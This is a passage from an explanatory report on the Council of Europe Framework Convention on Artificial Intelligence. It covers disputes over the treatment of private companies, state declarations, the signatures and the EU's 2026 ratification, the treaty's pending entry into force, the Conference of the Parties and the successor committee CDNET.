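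Defenders of the treaty reply that it leaves that case law untouched, so a person in a member state who suffers such an abuse can still bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. This is a fair answer for the 46 members, but it doesn't help people in the United States, Canada or Japan, where the court has no jurisdiction.

The Assembly had also concluded in 2020 that voluntary self-regulation was inadequate for AI, but the Explanatory Report accepts voluntary measures as one way to comply. Ævarsdóttir, who wrote the report on which the opinion was based, proposed no amendment on this point because she thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiation. She thought the reporting duty would partly compensate and hoped that peer pressure would make up the difference.

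On 11 March 2024, as the last plenary opened, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned that a treaty limited to public authorities would contradict the committee's mandate. The Supervisor had representatives in the EU's own delegation. The mandate was to write an instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors. This supports the Supervisor's reading but does not quite prove it, because the mandate did not mention companies by name. The final text partly meets the Supervisor's objection by imposing a duty concerning companies.

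The Supervisor also complained that such general and declaratory provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently. CAHAI had argued for general provisions in its 2020 feasibility study, saying that detailed rules could be premature and might obstruct innovation, and that states would more readily accept a looser text. The fight over companies supported the point about what states would accept. The concern that detailed rules could be premature looked weaker by March 2024, when the European Parliament passed the AI Act two days after the Supervisor's statement.

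Civil society groups and academics wrote in an open letter that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, used more moderate language in a statement at the end of the last plenary. It said that many AI systems come from private entities and that a separate regime for them, including non-binding regulation, left "an important protection gap".

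Under Article 3, the United States could join the treaty while relying on voluntary measures for private companies. That makes it less persuasive to defend the compromise by arguing that a stricter treaty without the United States would have missed many of the companies critics were most worried about. Kleijssen agreed that the text fell short of what CAHAI had led people to expect. He put his hopes in the Conference of the Parties, because similar committees had helped turn the conventions on data protection and cybercrime into global benchmarks.

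Stoyanova compared the published drafts and concluded that the negotiations had lowered the concrete level of protection, partly through the decision to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafts support this conclusion. The July 2023 draft no longer contained the right to human review. Stoyanova dates the loss of the other specific rights to the same draft, but it still gave people a right to know that they were dealing with a machine. The final version replaced this with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context".

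Her baseline was the Chair's opening proposal, which governments had never agreed to, so her comparison shows how far the text moved, not what states gave up. She still thinks the treaty obliges states to regulate private actors, much as the European Convention on Human Rights does, and that abstract wording need not mean weaker obligations.

### What states have declared

By the end of June 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had made a private-sector declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU declared the same when it ratified in May 2026, and said it would apply these chapters by implementing the AI Act.

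Because the EU relies on the AI Act, it also takes on the Act's limits. Some systems used in sensitive areas fall outside the Act's "high-risk" category if, for example, they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that only checks job applications for missing documents might be excluded this way. The EU added that other EU laws may also contribute, which could fill some of the gaps.

Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3 and names no law, regulator or programme, although a declaration is meant to specify how the state will meet its duty. As a Council of Europe member, Ukraine also went against the Assembly's call for all members to choose full application.

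The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Canada and Japan, which pushed for the opt-in, have all signed without making a declaration. They can wait until they ratify to make one, so none of them has yet had to state publicly what it will do about its companies.

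## What happened at adoption, in Vilnius and afterwards?

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and the first ten signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. More than two years later, the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, and only the EU is known to have ratified. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed but have no obligations under it yet.

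### From the last session to adoption

The CAI finished its draft on 14 March 2024 and sent it to the Committee of Ministers. The Parliamentary Assembly gave an advisory opinion in April, but the ministers kept the separate rule for private companies that the Assembly had called a loophole.

The foreign ministers adopted the text at their annual meeting in Strasbourg, near the end of Giakoumopoulos's time as Director General. Only the 46 member states can vote in the Committee of Ministers, so the non-members that had helped write the treaty had no vote at this stage either. In its announcement, the Council of Europe called the two options for private companies necessary "because of the differences in legal systems around the world". This explanation is close to the American argument and leaves out the Commission's wish to cover companies by default.

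### Four steps that are easy to confuse

News reports often treat a treaty as settled once governments have signed it, but signing is only the second of four steps:

| Step | What it does | Date for this treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Fixes the final wording, but binds nobody | 17 May 2024 |
| Signature | Shows that a government supports the treaty and may go on to ratify it | From 5 September 2024 |
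| Ratification | Gives formal consent to the obligations, usually after approval at home | EU only, 15 May 2026 |
| Entry into force | Starts the obligations for everyone who has ratified | Not yet |

A signatory has no deadline for ratifying and may never do so. Under international law, it should not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not have to carry out the articles.

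The Law Gazette reported from Vilnius that the treaty enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The exact date is the first day of the month after those three months end. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

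### The signing in Vilnius

The treaty opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers from the Council of Europe's member states. According to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*, the first signatories were seven Council of Europe members (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom), along with Israel, the United States and the EU. Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor, signed for the United Kingdom, and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, signed for the EU. Lithuania hosted the ceremony, but neither it nor any other EU country signed.

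Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, celebrated on X, writing "Europe's AI Act is going global". This somewhat overstated the AI Act's role. The treaty covers many of the same subjects, but it lets each state choose how to implement it, and many governments outside the EU helped to draft it.

Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, according to Eunews, but the first took twenty months.

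### Who has signed since

Eleven more states have signed, as the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the Council of Europe convention shows:

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
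| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

Five of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy.

In late October 2026 the Dutch database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification. At the start of December, the latest actions on the front page of the Council of Europe's Treaty Office concerned treaties on sport and television series. That page shows only a few recent actions, so a signature or ratification in November might not appear there. But the treaty cannot be in force yet. Even if four more states had ratified the day after the October count, the waiting period would run until February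 2027.

A slow start is not unusual for a treaty of this kind. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold for entry into force, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004.

### How the EU ratified

The EU signed in Vilnius "subject to its conclusion at a later date", so it still had to complete its own approval procedure. In November 2025 its delegation told the CAI that this was under way. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the Council of Europe treaty file. The EU's governments approved the convention on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which the Official Journal published on 13 May. The EU ratified on 15 May in Chișinău, Moldova, during the annual session of the Committee of Ministers, as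 the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

The decision also settled that the EU joins the treaty as a single party and its 27 member states do not ratify separately. The governments reasoned that the treaty overlaps so heavily with the AI Act and other EU law that the EU alone has the power to conclude it.

This makes entry into force harder. All 27 are members of the Council of Europe, but none of them can supply any of the three required member-state ratifications, which must come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those 19 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Entry into force now depends largely on states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and on several much smaller ones.

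### The United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and Japan

The British government has said the most about ratification but has not given a date. When the UK signed, the Ministry of Justice said that existing laws would be "enhanced" once the treaty took effect there. Its example was using parts of the Online Safety Act to deal better with biased data and unfair outcomes.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who advises a law firm on AI policy, has asked about UK ratification at least twice in the House of Lords. In February 2026 he quoted a minister's praise for the treaty as a "clear international baseline", replied "Fine words", and asked when the UK would ratify it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked again on 23 June, and the minister answered that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion, including over sector-by-sector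 regulation (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The minister was right that the treaty mostly builds on human rights law that already binds the UK. But it also contains duties on risk management, documentation and complaints, which the question was about. The answer fits poorly with the earlier promise to strengthen existing laws, and if ratification would change so little, it is hard to see why it should take so long.

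Canada seems to be taking steps towards ratifying or implementing the convention. In April 2026 the representatives of Canada, Moldova and Israel described efforts to speed up ratification, adapt domestic rules and develop policy tools, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The report summarises their remarks together, so it is unclear which of these things Canada is doing.

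The reports of that meeting and the previous one, in November 2025, contain no statement from the United States or Japan about ratifying. In the June debate, another British peer said the Americans were showing that they preferred leading the world in AI to regulating it internationally. That is an outsider's opinion, but the United States has done nothing in public since Vilnius to contradict it.

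### What a party will have to do

Most of the treaty's articles require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that serve a stated aim. The measures can be lighter or stricter depending on how severe and likely the harm is.

Some duties go well beyond the treatment of individuals, such as job applicants ranked by software. Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe, parties must seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. They must also try to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Their transparency rules must cover the identification of AI-generated content, and each party needs an independent body to oversee compliance.

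Other articles impose weaker obligations. Parties must promote digital literacy and seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI. The treaty only calls on them to allow, where appropriate, the testing of new systems in controlled settings under official supervision. Each party must also consider whether any uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but it doesn't have to ban anything if it finds no such use.

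### How the Conference of the Parties would check

The Conference of the Parties cannot exist until the treaty enters into force. Under Article 23, it is to identify problems in applying the treaty, including any that arise from the declarations parties make, and can recommend how to interpret the articles. It can also consider amendments, help settle disputes amicably and hold public hearings. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The Council of Europe's Secretariat will support it, and parties from outside the organisation will have to contribute to the cost.

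The Council of Europe expects the Conference's findings and recommendations to "help to ensure States' compliance". Since the recommendations are not binding, this will depend mostly on persuasion. The toughest power in the article, which is unrelated to AI, allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious breach of the organisation's basic principles.

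The parties must agree the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of entry into force, and this could cause an early dispute. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If all the present signatories ratified and the other 20 had one vote each, the EU could outvote all 20 combined. The non-European parties might well object, and under consensus any one of them could block the rules. If the EU does not get the 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU, which would presumably secure similar voting weight.

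The EU's governments have also carried the argument about national security into the Conference. In their decision, they told the Commission not to discuss AI activities related to national security there or take any position on them. If the United States ratified and raised the subject again, the Commission would have no authority to answer.

### The committee that replaced the CAI

The CAI kept working after Vilnius, mainly on how governments might apply the treaty. Its chief product is HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), about 90 people from justice ministries, data protection authorities, parliaments and other bodies attended a training course on it in June 2025. Ukraine tried the method in a programme where AI and blockchain start-ups work with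 regulators. At its last plenary, in November 2025, the CAI adopted supporting materials for analysing risks in context.

Its mandate ended that December. The ministers' deputies had decided on 18 November to create a successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which has operated since 1 January 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, CDNET acts as "custodian" of the treaty until the Conference of the Parties exists. Under its terms of reference, this means following and promoting signatures and ratifications, so CDNET cannot supervise how states apply the treaty.

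CDNET first met in Strasbourg from 15 to 17 April 2026, with many of the people who had taken part in the CAI. The delegates elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain, who had chaired the CAI's last plenary, as Chair, and Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the negotiation, as his deputy. Gianluca Esposito, Giakoumopoulos's successor, opened the meeting and urged everyone to work towards ratification. The former CAI leadership reported nearly 100 activities to promote the treaty since the CAI's last plenary. Despite this promotion, there have been few ratifications, although several governments may still be preparing theirs.

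South Korea and Egypt, which had not taken part in the negotiation, asked for observer status and called the convention a valuable reference for their own policies. The delegates also discussed whether CDNET should deal only with AI or also with fields such as quantum computing and neurotechnology, but did not decide. The committee's third plenary is due in April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*.
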